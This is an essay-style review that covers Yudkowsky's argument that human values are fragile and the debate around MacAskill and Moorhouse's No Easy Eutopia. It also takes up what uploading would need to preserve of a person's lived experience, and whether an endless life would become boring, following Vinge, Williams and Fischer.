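A mind without boredom would have no variety in its life. Suppose the best experience available is worth 10 points an hour by the mind's own standards, and the next best is worth 9.9. A human would happily give up a tenth of a point now and then for a change, but a mind without boredom gains nothing from the change, so it would always choose the best experience. More generally, an agent that pursues its goals single-mindedly will give up all of something it does not value for even a slight gain in what it does value.

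Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that boredom is useful to every mind, since a mind that never tries anything new may miss something better. He answered that most minds would explore only while they expected to gain from it. If a mind has a million hours left, finding an experience worth 0.1 points more per hour gains it up to 100,000 points, which justifies a long search. As better experiences become harder to find, the mind does best to stop looking and repeat the best one so far, whereas people want novelty for its own sake.

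His answer works best for a mind that has a fixed set of experiences and no serious problems left to solve. A mind that faces rivals or difficult engineering would have to keep learning, so even a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might do remarkable science. This would preserve some of what people value about discovery, but it would not give anyone there varied pleasures, or any pleasure.

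Yudkowsky described two cases. In one, a mind wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without having done either. In the other, a machine makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He was unsure whether the second case is possible.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. Yudkowsky adds that if an alien species independently evolved just these few qualities, "we might even want to be friends". If aliens could have these qualities, a worthwhile future does not strictly need to inherit them from humans. Inheritance still matters because a mind is very unlikely to get them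 by accident.

Yudkowsky also replied to readers who found his view provincial and were happy to let strange beings pursue their own goals. He said he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not share. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips does not have. People who imagine a wonderful alien civilisation usually assume that its members are conscious, enjoy themselves and learn new things, standards that look universal only because they are familiar.

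The Effective Altruism Forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* defends the narrower view that posthuman experiences have value only as far as they resemble human ones. A commenter objected that a species without love or humour could dismiss both for the same reason. Yudkowsky can avoid this objection because he thinks experiences very unlike ours can still be good.

### When losing one component costs most of the worth

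Yudkowsky's fourth premise depends on how the components of value combine. Let happiness, h, and novelty, n, each be measured from 0 to 1. The value of a future is h × n if the two multiply, or (h + n)/2 if they add with equal weight.

| Future | h | n | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and varied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Happy, slightly repetitive | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Happy, half as varied | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
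| One happy experience forever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If a future's value is its happiness multiplied by its novelty, a happy future of endless repetition is worth nothing. If the two are added instead, that future keeps half its value. Even with multiplication, a small loss of novelty does little harm, and all the value disappears only if novelty falls to zero. A lack of boredom is serious because an agent that puts no value on novelty may let it fall that far.

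Components can also combine in intermediate ways. If value is h × (0.6 + 0.4n), where h is happiness and n is novelty, novelty makes happiness more valuable, but repeated happiness still keeps 60 per cent of its value. People who think that repeating a joy makes it no less joyful may find this formula more accurate than simple multiplication. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only the quality of experience matters, would give novelty no independent weight. The example of the unconscious machine is therefore better evidence for the fourth premise than the example of boredom, because if nobody feels anything, there is no happiness for the other components to add to.

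The Alignment Forum's page *Complexity of value* explains fragility by noting that dialling nine digits of a friend's ten-digit number does not reach someone 90 per cent like the friend. It also distinguishes fragility from complexity, the claim that no short set of rules can capture what people value. Value could be complex without being fragile. If it were a sum of a thousand equally weighted components, writing it down would take a long time, but leaving one out would lose only a tenth of one per cent of the total.

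### Whose values a future would inherit

Human values conflict, both between people and within one person. The road dispute in *Creating Friendly AI* can be resolved because both parties want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. But a dispute over how much animal suffering matters may continue even after everyone agrees on the facts.

Some present agreement about values may also disappear once people can design new kinds of minds. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compared three theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it depends on the quality of conscious experience. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. All three groups would now help people in similar ways, because money, health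 and education usually serve all three aims. But they would disagree about a "happiness machine" that felt constant bliss without growth or autonomy. A hedonist might want to fill the galaxy with such machines, while an objective-list theorist might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

Yudkowsky used the term coherent extrapolated volition for his proposal that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. This would settle disagreements about values only if people's considered values converged. MacAskill described three possibilities in the comments to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary he and Moorhouse wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum. In the first, there is almost no convergence between minds with different preferences, even in good conditions. In the second, humans converge with each other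 but not with aliens or AIs. In the third, a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

The case for preserving specifically human values would be stronger if only humans converged on the correct moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less plausible than it first appears. If the best futures are a very small target, similar preferences would not be enough for all humans to converge on it. They would need something else, such as much stronger arguments for the correct moral view, and those arguments might also persuade other minds.

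Yudkowsky has a reply, because he thinks the target depends on human beings. If "good" refers to what human standards pick out, it is no coincidence that humans tend to aim near it. But this does not show that every human's standards pick out the same thing. If people's standards differ in detail and small differences are disastrous, one person's ideal future could be nearly worthless to another.

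That conclusion would give people a motive to seize power. MacAskill gave the example of someone who holds a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold, which raises the value of the future by about one part in a million by their own standards. He compared this with a world where minds broadly converge and a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival there by one part in 100,000 does the same amount of good, since 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001. He thought a person who devoted their life to the problem could do better without seeking power.

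### Passing on present mistakes

Carrying human values into the future might also preserve human errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with serious wrongs such as slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment. Often even the victims did not find it obvious that these practices were wrong. If Roman slaveholders had built a superintelligence and given it their values, it might have spread slavery throughout the galaxy.

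In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that future minds should inherit human metamorals as well as human morals. Metamorals are the higher rules that lead people to abandon old ones. Slaveholders, for example, already believed that some people deserved fair treatment, so critics of slavery could ask what justified excluding the rest. A mind that inherited both morals and metamorals could correct its morals without treating every possible change as an improvement.

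The reply covers errors that people would recognise after careful thought, but not mistakes in the metamorals themselves, because a mind that relied on a faulty standard could use it to defend its own faults. Leaving metamorals out would not solve this, since the mind would need some other standard for deciding which changes were improvements. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society that kept its early 21st-century values might miss a great deal of moral progress, while one whose values drifted away from anything human might end up with worthless ones.

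### *No Easy Eutopia* and its critics

Moorhouse and MacAskill developed the idea of fragility by asking how small a target the best futures are. They give human extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. Humanity would reach the best feasible future if things went exceptionally well, with a result about as good as the best one in 10,000 outcomes. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, and they call any future worth more than that "mostly great".

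They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom, peace and great happiness on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. They argue that even this might fall far short of being mostly great. Its people could be wrong about the treatment of digital minds, the ideal size of the population or how to share out the resources of space, and might never notice.

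In an illustrative model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Fewer than 2 per cent of futures reach half that value. If the five factors were averaged instead of multiplied, about 69 per cent of futures would reach half the value that only one in a thousand exceeds. The result therefore depends heavily on multiplying the factors, and the model itself provides no evidence for doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the example of a person whose life is going very well except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to the average than to that of the best lives.

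Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and the long-term future, objected that if the future's value is extremely fragile, people have less reason to work on improving it, because they will still get many other factors wrong after fixing one. Raising the future from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth leaves it almost as far from the best as before. He thought people could do much more good by preventing a catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship, in a world that was already likely to get things right.

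MacAskill answered that this depends on the number of factors. If each factor reaches 0.9, the product of five is 0.59, but the product of a hundred is about 0.00003. Moorhouse added that making the factors rise and fall together would help even if none of them improved on average. In the five-factor model, perfect correlation raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/6.

They also argue that if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way achieves only about one 20-billionth of what humanity could, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. One way to resist this argument is to hold that value has an upper limit, in which case a common-sense utopia could already achieve more than half of the maximum.

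Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such a limit creates new problems. Suppose that one star system of flourishing lives gets halfway to the upper limit, and one star system of suffering gets halfway to a matching lower limit. If people count the good and the bad separately, a single miserable star system among 10²² happy ones reduces the total from nearly 1 to about 0.5, where 1 is the upper limit. If they instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a million galaxies of misery and a million of joy would cancel out, and one more happy star system could make the whole future mostly great.

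The commenter OscarD suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. One happy star system would then barely affect the result. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But MacAskill thought it would probably imply that human extinction in the near future would be good, because the worst possible futures would outweigh the best.

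Each alternative has some strange consequence, but so does the view that Moorhouse and MacAskill favour. On their view, it can be better to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They admit that they intuitively have a strong preference for the utopia, but conclude that this intuition is mistaken. Someone who trusts the intuition more than the arguments about scale can reasonably keep an upper limit on value and accept that the limit needs a better formula.

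Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion is also weaker than Yudkowsky's. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves only 0.00001 of the best possible value. All the joy and freedom in it would be real, and it could still be far better than the present world. A universe of paperclips would contain no joy or freedom. Human values could therefore be fragile in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense, where small errors lose most of the possible value, but not in Yudkowsky's, where small errors leave almost nothing of value.

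Another participant in the thread asked why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss, and suggested making society better at improving from wherever it is. Moorhouse replied that he hoped both approaches would usually lead to the same actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. The participant pointed out that the two approaches can conflict, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best possible future.

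## What it means to keep one's lived experience

Human values could shape the whole future even if nobody kept the life they had before the Singularity. Keeping that life would take more than storing facts about it, because some of what makes a person's past her own can disappear while every stored fact survives. Advocates who hoped to keep their own lives usually spoke of keeping their memories, which they treated as information a computer could copy.

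### Five parts of a lived experience

For the woman whose father taught her to swim, the experience of that afternoon has at least five parts:

- **The record** is the information about what happened, such as the name of the lake and her age at the time.
- **Recall from the inside** is her ability to return to the scene as the child in the water, with his hand under her back.
- **Felt quality** is the fear and delight that come back when she remembers.
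- **Significance** is what the afternoon means to her. She thinks of it as the day she learned to trust him.
- **Place in a life story** is how it connects with everything else she has lived through. It happened in the last summer before her parents separated.

Suppose she loses her memory but has kept a complete diary. She can look up everything that happened at the lake, and may find it touching, but she learns it as a biographer would. Something similar happens in Alzheimer's disease, which particularly damages people's ability to recall single episodes in detail. Rasmussen, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The days we never forget*, asked 28 older adults with the disease and 29 healthy ones how they had heard about major news events from each decade of their lives. The patients reported fewer such memories. The researchers also asked how strongly people relived each memory they reported,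 since a person can know what happened without reliving it.

A machine could also have a record of someone's life without being able to remember it. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A faithful model of that brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

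Significance can change while the record and the recall stay the same. At forty, the woman learns from an aunt that her father was terrified of water and had secretly taken lessons so he could teach her. She remembers nothing new about the afternoon, but it now matters more to her.

She could also keep every memory of her father but lose their order. She might remember a bitter quarrel and a reconciliation, but not which came first. If the quarrel came last, he died estranged from her, and she could not work that out from either memory alone.

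People also give some years more weight than others. Older adults recall unusually many events from about age 10 to 30, a pattern psychologists call the reminiscence bump. *Understanding the reminiscence bump*, a systematic review, includes two small experiments in which older adults had especially vivid memories of hearing major news at those ages. An upload with equally good recordings of every year would have more information about her life than an ordinary person has about theirs, but her youth might no longer stand out.

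### A funeral remembered without grief

Suppose the woman becomes an upload after her father dies. Grief keeps interrupting her work, so she removes her capacity to grieve but keeps all her memories. She can recall the hymns, the rain and her own crying at his funeral more accurately than anyone else who was there, but she feels no sorrow. She knows that she once grieved, much as someone who has lost their sense of smell knows that bread used to smell good.

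What she experiences when she remembers depends on both her stored data and the mind that recalls them. Her capacity for grief, which also responded to other losses, produced her sorrow again each time she remembered the funeral. Without that capacity, she experiences the same data differently.

The change also affects memories she never thought of as sad. After her father's death, the afternoon at the lake was both happy and painful to remember, but now it is only pleasant. She has altered hundreds of old memories by editing one emotion, although an engineer who compared her stored data before and after the edit would find nothing missing.

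Removing grief is different from letting it fade. Most people can eventually remember a parent's funeral calmly, and nobody thinks they have lost part of their past. They still have the capacity for grief, so a song or an old coat can bring it back, and they understand why they cried because they can still feel what they felt then. A woman who has removed her grief can explain her crying only as a doctor explains a symptom, without being able to feel what caused it.

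Significance can also survive without feeling. She may still believe that her father's death was the worst thing that ever happened to her, visit his grave and keep a promise she made to him. A surgeon who feels no pity during an operation may likewise be acting out of concern for the patient. If the daughter's belief about her father's death still guides what she does, she has kept some of the funeral's significance, but if she only repeats it when asked, she is closer to the woman reading her own diary.

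Some changes to the mind that remembers are welcome. When she has a child of her own, she may understand for the first time how patient her father was, and the afternoon at the lake becomes a better memory. To keep her lived experience, it is more reasonable to require that she can still remember an event much as it once felt to her, whatever else she has come to feel about it, than to require that her mind stay exactly the same. Under the stricter requirement, parenthood would destroy her lived experience. An upload who switched off her grief for a time could still keep her lived experience, provided she was sometimes willing to switch the grief back on.

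### What ordinary people keep

Ordinary people can get about a third of the details of their past wrong without noticing, though the same errors in an upload might seem to be serious damage. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015), in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, studied how Americans remembered hearing about the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They gave out their first questionnaire between 17 and 21 September and repeated it 11, 35 and 119 months after the attacks. Of the 2,117 people who returned the first one, 202 completed all four.

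Each questionnaire had the same six questions about the moment people heard the news: how they heard it, where they were, what they were doing, how they felt, whom they first spoke to and what they had been doing just before. The researchers counted a later answer as consistent if it fell into the same category as the original one. After 11 months, 63 per cent of answers were consistent. The figure was 56 per cent after 35 months and about 60 per cent after ten years, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

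People rarely noticed that their memories had changed. After ten years, all but one of the 202 people could still answer at least five of the six questions. When 92 of them rated their confidence from 1 to 5, the average was above 4. More confident people were not noticeably more consistent.

Many of the errors also lasted. One participant first reported making breakfast in the kitchen. A year later, they remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in both later questionnaires they remembered ironing there. Participants who gave an inconsistent answer were more likely to repeat it than to return to their original account.

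People did correct some mistakes about the attacks themselves. The share who knew where President Bush had been fell from 90 to 60 per cent in the first year, then rose to 85 per cent after Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed him in a classroom. The participant who misremembered being in the dorm room instead of the kitchen had no similar reminder. If that person became an upload, even a perfect copy of their memory would include this mistake.

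Cuc, Hirst and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Memory for the Terrorist Attack of September 11*, found that over the first three years of the same project, people remembered their emotional reactions worse than where they had been or who had told them. In the ten-year results, leaving out the question about feelings, one of six, raises the average consistency from about 60 to 65 per cent. This implies that only about a third of the answers about feelings matched the original ones, since (6 × 0.60) − (5 × 0.65) = 0.35. But the question tested whether people could name their original emotion. Someone might forget that they had felt numb on the day and still feel sorrow when they think about it.

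The participants did not represent Americans in general, as 72 per cent were women and about half had been students at the time of the attacks. The researchers also had to assume that the first answers were accurate. Hearing about a public disaster may also be unlike attending a parent's funeral. In *Flashbulb Memories in the Communication of the Diagnosis of Visual Impairment*, mothers described twice, ten years apart, how they had learned of their child's condition. The second time, 53.3 per cent remembered their first account literally and another 44.7 per cent kept its meaning in different words. The researchers in this study counted answers with the same meaning, so their figures are not directly comparable with the American ones, but people may well remember news better when it changes their own lives. Hirst and colleagues found no such advantage among people who had suffered a loss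 or inconvenience in the attacks, but they grouped people who had lost a friend with people whose classes had been cancelled.

Remembering may change a memory. A new memory is fragile at first and gradually stabilises, a process called consolidation. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, recalling a stable memory can make it fragile again until the brain restabilises it. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. They later played the tone as a reminder and injected the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats then showed much less fear of the tone, but the drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the reminder.

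Reconsolidation does not make every memory easy to rewrite. The review *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* notes that memories that come from intensive training, or that are weeks or months old, often resist disruption, although some experimenters have disrupted even long-lasting ones. Reconsolidation might help explain how the kitchen became a dorm room, but Hirst and colleagues did not test this. They thought people may confuse things they did at different times on the same day.

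### Preserving a brain

People who die before uploading becomes possible could keep their memories only if someone preserved their brains. Patients still remember their pasts after operations in which doctors cool the brain until its electrical activity stops, which is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. It is less clear which physical features of the brain store them.

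Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*, recruiting 33 through publications on the physical traces of memory and 279 through a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections.

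The researchers then asked about aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which chemicals fix brain tissue in place before it is cooled. The median respondent gave a 41 per cent chance that an animal's brain, if perfectly preserved this way, would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so the median lies between two groups that disagree. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory build a working digital version of the brain that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, or 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells.

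Only 12 per cent of the memory researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The survey's examples of a memory were a route through a maze and a password. Someone could extract a password from a preserved brain without learning anything about what its owner's life was like. Asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 43 per cent of respondents chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. They seem to have thought that stored data might be hard to interpret without knowing more about the mind that used it.

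Preservation methods have improved since the survey. Researchers at Nectome preserved whole pig brains well enough to trace the connections between neurons, according to the abstract of their 2026 preprint, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. They had to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. Future Timeline (2026) reports that the synapses, the junctions between neurons, were clearly visible, and that brains might be stored at about −35°C. If most neuroscientists are right about where memories are stored, this method could keep much of the record. It would not keep the ability to recall, because the chemicals stop all brain activity. Someone would have to build a working mind from the preserved structure.

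Few people die under such controlled conditions. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a forum post about another 2026 preprint, describes a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before his legal death and then had no blood flow for three hours. After four years in liquid nitrogen, samples of his brain had shrunk severely, although the researchers could still identify synapses. A synapse shows that two cells were connected, but recovering a memory might require tracing each connection across the brain and knowing how strong it was.

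*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdas and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to preserve brain tissue so that it could work again. The researchers cooled the mouse hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming many memories, into a glass-like state without ice. After warming, it recovered for a short time, in both slices and whole brains. FAU, the researchers' university, reports in *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026) that electrical signals reappeared spontaneously. The researchers could also trigger long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that is important for learning.

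This comes closer to preserving a mind that can remember, because the original tissue works again. But long-term potentiation is a change in the connections between cells, and triggering it does not show that the tissue could form a new memory or that any old one had survived. German told BBC Science Focus (*We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*) that the study was a proof of principle and did not show that anyone could preserve a whole animal.

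### Building a mind from a brain

Uploading would require what Zanichelli and colleagues call an emulation, a model that produces the same behaviour as a brain through the same internal causes. The imaginary model of the diarist is only a simulation, because it matches her words through different internal causes.

Scientists now have complete wiring maps of adult fruit-fly brains and computer models that reproduce some of their circuits' activity. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each signal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At the lower price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion.

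*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, could arrive within a decade. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' survey expected one around 2125.

Most present models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals that affect mood and emotion, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole networks of neurons respond. An early emulation of the woman might therefore have a complete map of her neurons and still be unable to grieve, although she never asked for that change. Researchers could check whether the emulation remembered the hymns at her father's funeral, but it would be harder to check whether remembering them felt the same. Zanichelli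 and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report. Passing every test would not settle whether the emulation was the original woman or a new person with her memories.

### Why the past is worth keeping

One reason people might want to preserve their past is that experience gives them knowledge. The woman knows what grief is like, how her father treated a frightened child and which of her own decisions turned out badly. But a good written account could teach her most of this more reliably than memory. The people in Hirst and colleagues' study would learn more about their own morning of 11 September by rereading their first answers than by trying to remember it. An account might not teach her what grief feels like, but a memory copied from another mourner could, and she would not accept that memory in place of her own.

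Her own memories matter partly because she is attached to particular people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that people have reason to love someone because of the relationship they share, including its history. This explains why the woman would not replace her father with an equally kind man, or her afternoon at the lake with somebody else's. Attachment also requires less accuracy than knowledge does, so she can be wrong about which lake it was, as long as her father did teach her to swim.

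However, a shared history can give someone a reason for love even if they have forgotten it. A man with dementia still has reason to love the wife he no longer recognises. He has lost access to that reason, and this loss is more serious for someone who can edit her own mind. Yudkowsky expected self-improving minds to discard goals for which they had no reasons. If the woman forgot what she and her father had done together, she might see her love for him as one of those goals and remove it.

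Some people also value past experience for its own sake. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing, even when they could replace it with a somewhat better one. If the memory of the afternoon at the lake is valuable in this way, the woman has reason to refuse a happier artificial one.

The objection is that forgetting an experience does not remove it from her life. She spent a happy afternoon with her father, and nothing she does to her mind can change that. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) also suggests that people care less about past experiences than future ones. A patient wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. He hopes he had the ten hours yesterday, although this would mean more pain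 in his life as a whole.

Pain may be a special case, since most people would be upset to learn that their happy childhood had never happened. But their reaction would be about the childhood, and it does not show that remembering is good in itself. That would require them to value remembering as well as having lived, as many people do when they look through old photographs with no wish to learn anything.

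The woman's grief at the funeral is harder to defend in this way, because it is mostly painful. Her best reason for keeping it is her attachment to her father. She may think loving him includes being able to mourn him. Then removing her grief would take away part of her love. Someone who thinks love can be complete without grief would lose much less by removing it.

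## Whether a mind must grow to live a very long time

Near the end of his 1993 essay, Vinge gave a reason to doubt that anyone could live for a very long time and stay the same person. He argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity will, within a few millennia, resemble a "repeating tape loop" more than a person. If it grows for long enough instead, it may look back and have little fellow-feeling with the person it used to be.

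The loss of fellow-feeling threatens only people who have to grow, so it matters whether a mind that doesn't grow would really end up repeating itself like a tape loop. Running the mind faster would not prevent this. Vinge thought that a human-like mind working a million times faster than ours would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, each of which would be about 19,000 years to the mind. In his replies to the 1998 commenters, he said he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a million he would have to become something much greater. He did not base any of these figures on measurements.

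### Forgetting and repeating

A mind can run out of room for memories without running out of new things to do. Suppose the woman's memory has a fixed capacity, just enough to hold the memories formed in 80 years of life. After 8,000 years, she can remember at most 1 per cent of her life in the same detail. She might remember one period clearly and lose the rest, or keep a rough outline of everything. She could still have avoided repeating herself, perhaps by spending one century as a sailor and another as a composer, even if she has forgotten almost all her time at sea. Conversely, a clerk with a perfect memory could live the same day a million times and remember each repetition.

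In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated that a normal adult remembers around a billion bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988) explained the method for a general audience in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. According to Merkle, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short pieces of music. Minutes or days later the experimenters tested them, often with multiple-choice questions that even a vague memory could answer. Landauer estimated how much they had learned by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, then divided by the time they had spent on it. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

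Each bit can take two values, so a store of a billion bits, about 125 megabytes, has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 301 million digits. A mind that entered a new state a thousand times a second for a trillion years would pass through about 3 × 10²² states, and 75 bits are enough to tell that many apart. A finite system that receives nothing from outside and follows fixed rules must eventually return to an earlier state, but one with a billion bits need not do so within a few thousand years.

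Nor does avoiding exact repetition make a life varied. A clock that also shows the date never shows the same thing twice.

An upload might not have to forget much anyway. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, 8,000 years of experience come to about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, or 63 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. She could add that much storage without becoming any cleverer, if her mind could make use of it. The brain may also have room to spare. Merkle cites estimates of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and if each held a single bit, even the lower number would take about 160,000 years to fill at the same rate. Landauer suspected, however, that people recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than their memories need. If so, filling the surplus would make memories harder to use. In a reply titled *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive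 Capacities* (Landauer, 1988), he also warned against reading his figure as a limit on the brain.

### What would make a tape loop likely

Vinge's claim is therefore about psychology. It requires that a person whose abilities stay the same will eventually stop finding new things to do, or stop wanting to find them.

Forgetting could cause a long-lived mind to repeat itself. A woman who has forgotten her last thousand years may face a choice she has faced before, with the same character and reasons, and choose the same way. Something similar happens in transient global amnesia, a temporary loss of the ability to form new memories. Patients often ask the same questions every few minutes, in nearly the same words. But they forget almost at once and usually stay in the same room with the same people. Someone who remembers 80 years' worth of experience, in a world that keeps changing, is much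 less likely to repeat herself.

A limited range of interests could also cause it. Suppose she has 20 interests and each can absorb her for ten years. Pursued one at a time, they last 200 years. If every combination of three counts as a new way to live and also lasts ten years, the 1,140 combinations last 11,400 years. This assumes that sailing, music and astronomy together would feel new to someone who had already combined sailing and music with botany, which may not be true.

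To support Vinge, psychologists would need to show that people's interests narrow because of the years they have lived. Many old people settle into routines, but they also have weaker bodies, fewer living friends and little time to finish anything new. Psychologists would have to find the same narrowing in people who stayed healthy, made new friends and expected to live for centuries more, and show that it continued as older memories faded. Nobody has lived much beyond 120, so the evidence covers only a small part of the period Vinge had in mind.

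### Williams and the Makropulos case

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought boredom would set in much sooner. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discussed a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir that stopped her ageing. She has been 42 for three hundred years and is now bored, cold and joyless. She refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought her boredom came from having a human character at all, not from anything peculiar to her.

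His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that one will go on living: a woman who wants to die may still want her toothache treated for as long as she is alive. A categorical desire gives her a reason to go on living, as when she wants to see her daughter grow up or to finish a book. Williams then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A person has reason to want an endless life only if the one who lives it is really that person, and if the life serves aims the person has now.
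2. Over an endless life, the person's character either stays the same or changes.
3. If it stays the same, everything that could matter to someone with that character eventually happens. The categorical desires run out, and boredom follows.
4. If it changes, it is unclear why the later character's aims should give the present person a reason to go on.
5. Therefore nobody has a reason to want an endless human life.

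Williams's worry resembles Vinge's, but Vinge was concerned with a fixed capacity and Williams with a fixed character. A woman whose intelligence never changed might still develop new tastes every few centuries and so avoid the repetition Vinge feared. Williams would then ask what those future tastes have to do with her now. If she sees them as growing out of her present interests, as a love of opera can grow out of singing in a choir, she can answer him, at least for the next change.

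### Pleasures that people can repeat

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in a 1994 essay, "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", translated into Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (Fischer, 2016). He points out that Williams often wrote as if an endless life had to consist of one endlessly absorbing activity. Almost anything becomes dull if people do it without a break, but an immortal could mix friendship, study, exercise and much else, just as mortals do.

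Fischer also thought that Williams held endless lives to an unfair standard by asking for something that would make boredom unthinkable. An ordinary life can include long periods of boredom and even pain and still be well worth living. When people call chess endlessly fascinating, they may mean that it rarely disappoints them, or that a game is full of fascinating moments. They hardly ever mean that they could play forever and be fascinated at every moment, and Fischer saw no reason why an immortal should need such constant fascination.

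Fischer then distinguished between self-exhausting and repeatable pleasures. In his example of the first kind, a man who is afraid of heights climbs Mount Whitney to prove that he can, is deeply satisfied, and never wants to climb it again. Good food and music are repeatable, because people can enjoy them fully and still want them again later. Fischer suspected that immortality seems dull to philosophers who think only of self-exhausting pleasures.

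How far this helps an immortal depends on whether a repeatable pleasure recovers completely between occasions. Suppose that each time the woman hears a favourite piece of music, it gives her 99.9 per cent of the pleasure it gave the time before. She would not notice the difference. But after 1,000 hearings she would get 37 per cent of the original pleasure, and after 12,000, or one a month for a thousand years, almost none. If the pleasure recovers fully, or settles at some comfortable level, she can go on enjoying the piece forever. She might not be able to tell which is true within an ordinary lifetime, because the loss could be slower still. If each hearing kept 99.99 per cent of the pleasure, 80 years of monthly hearings would leave 91 per cent of it, but 8,000 years would leave almost none.

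Williams could also object that the desire for music may be only conditional. A music lover might enjoy concerts while she is alive without regarding the next one as a reason to stay alive. But some people do seem to live for such things, and it is hard to see why someone who wakes up glad of the day ahead needs a grander reason to stay alive.

A. G. Gorman offers a reading of Williams meant to escape the charge of unfairness, but concludes that even the best version of the argument proves less than Williams wanted. People with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, though nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. This is a serious warning for anyone offered an irreversible elixir, but it matters much less to an upload who can stop when she likes, because she can live another century and find out whether she still enjoys it.

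According to Burley (2009), Jeremy Wisnewski agreed with Fischer that Williams was too gloomy, but thought Fischer's reply needed to distinguish two kinds of boredom. Fischer's comparison with ordinary lives works well for temporary boredom, even if it lasts a decade. It works less well for someone who has correctly concluded that nothing is left worth doing, since people in that state do not usually think their lives are going well on the whole.

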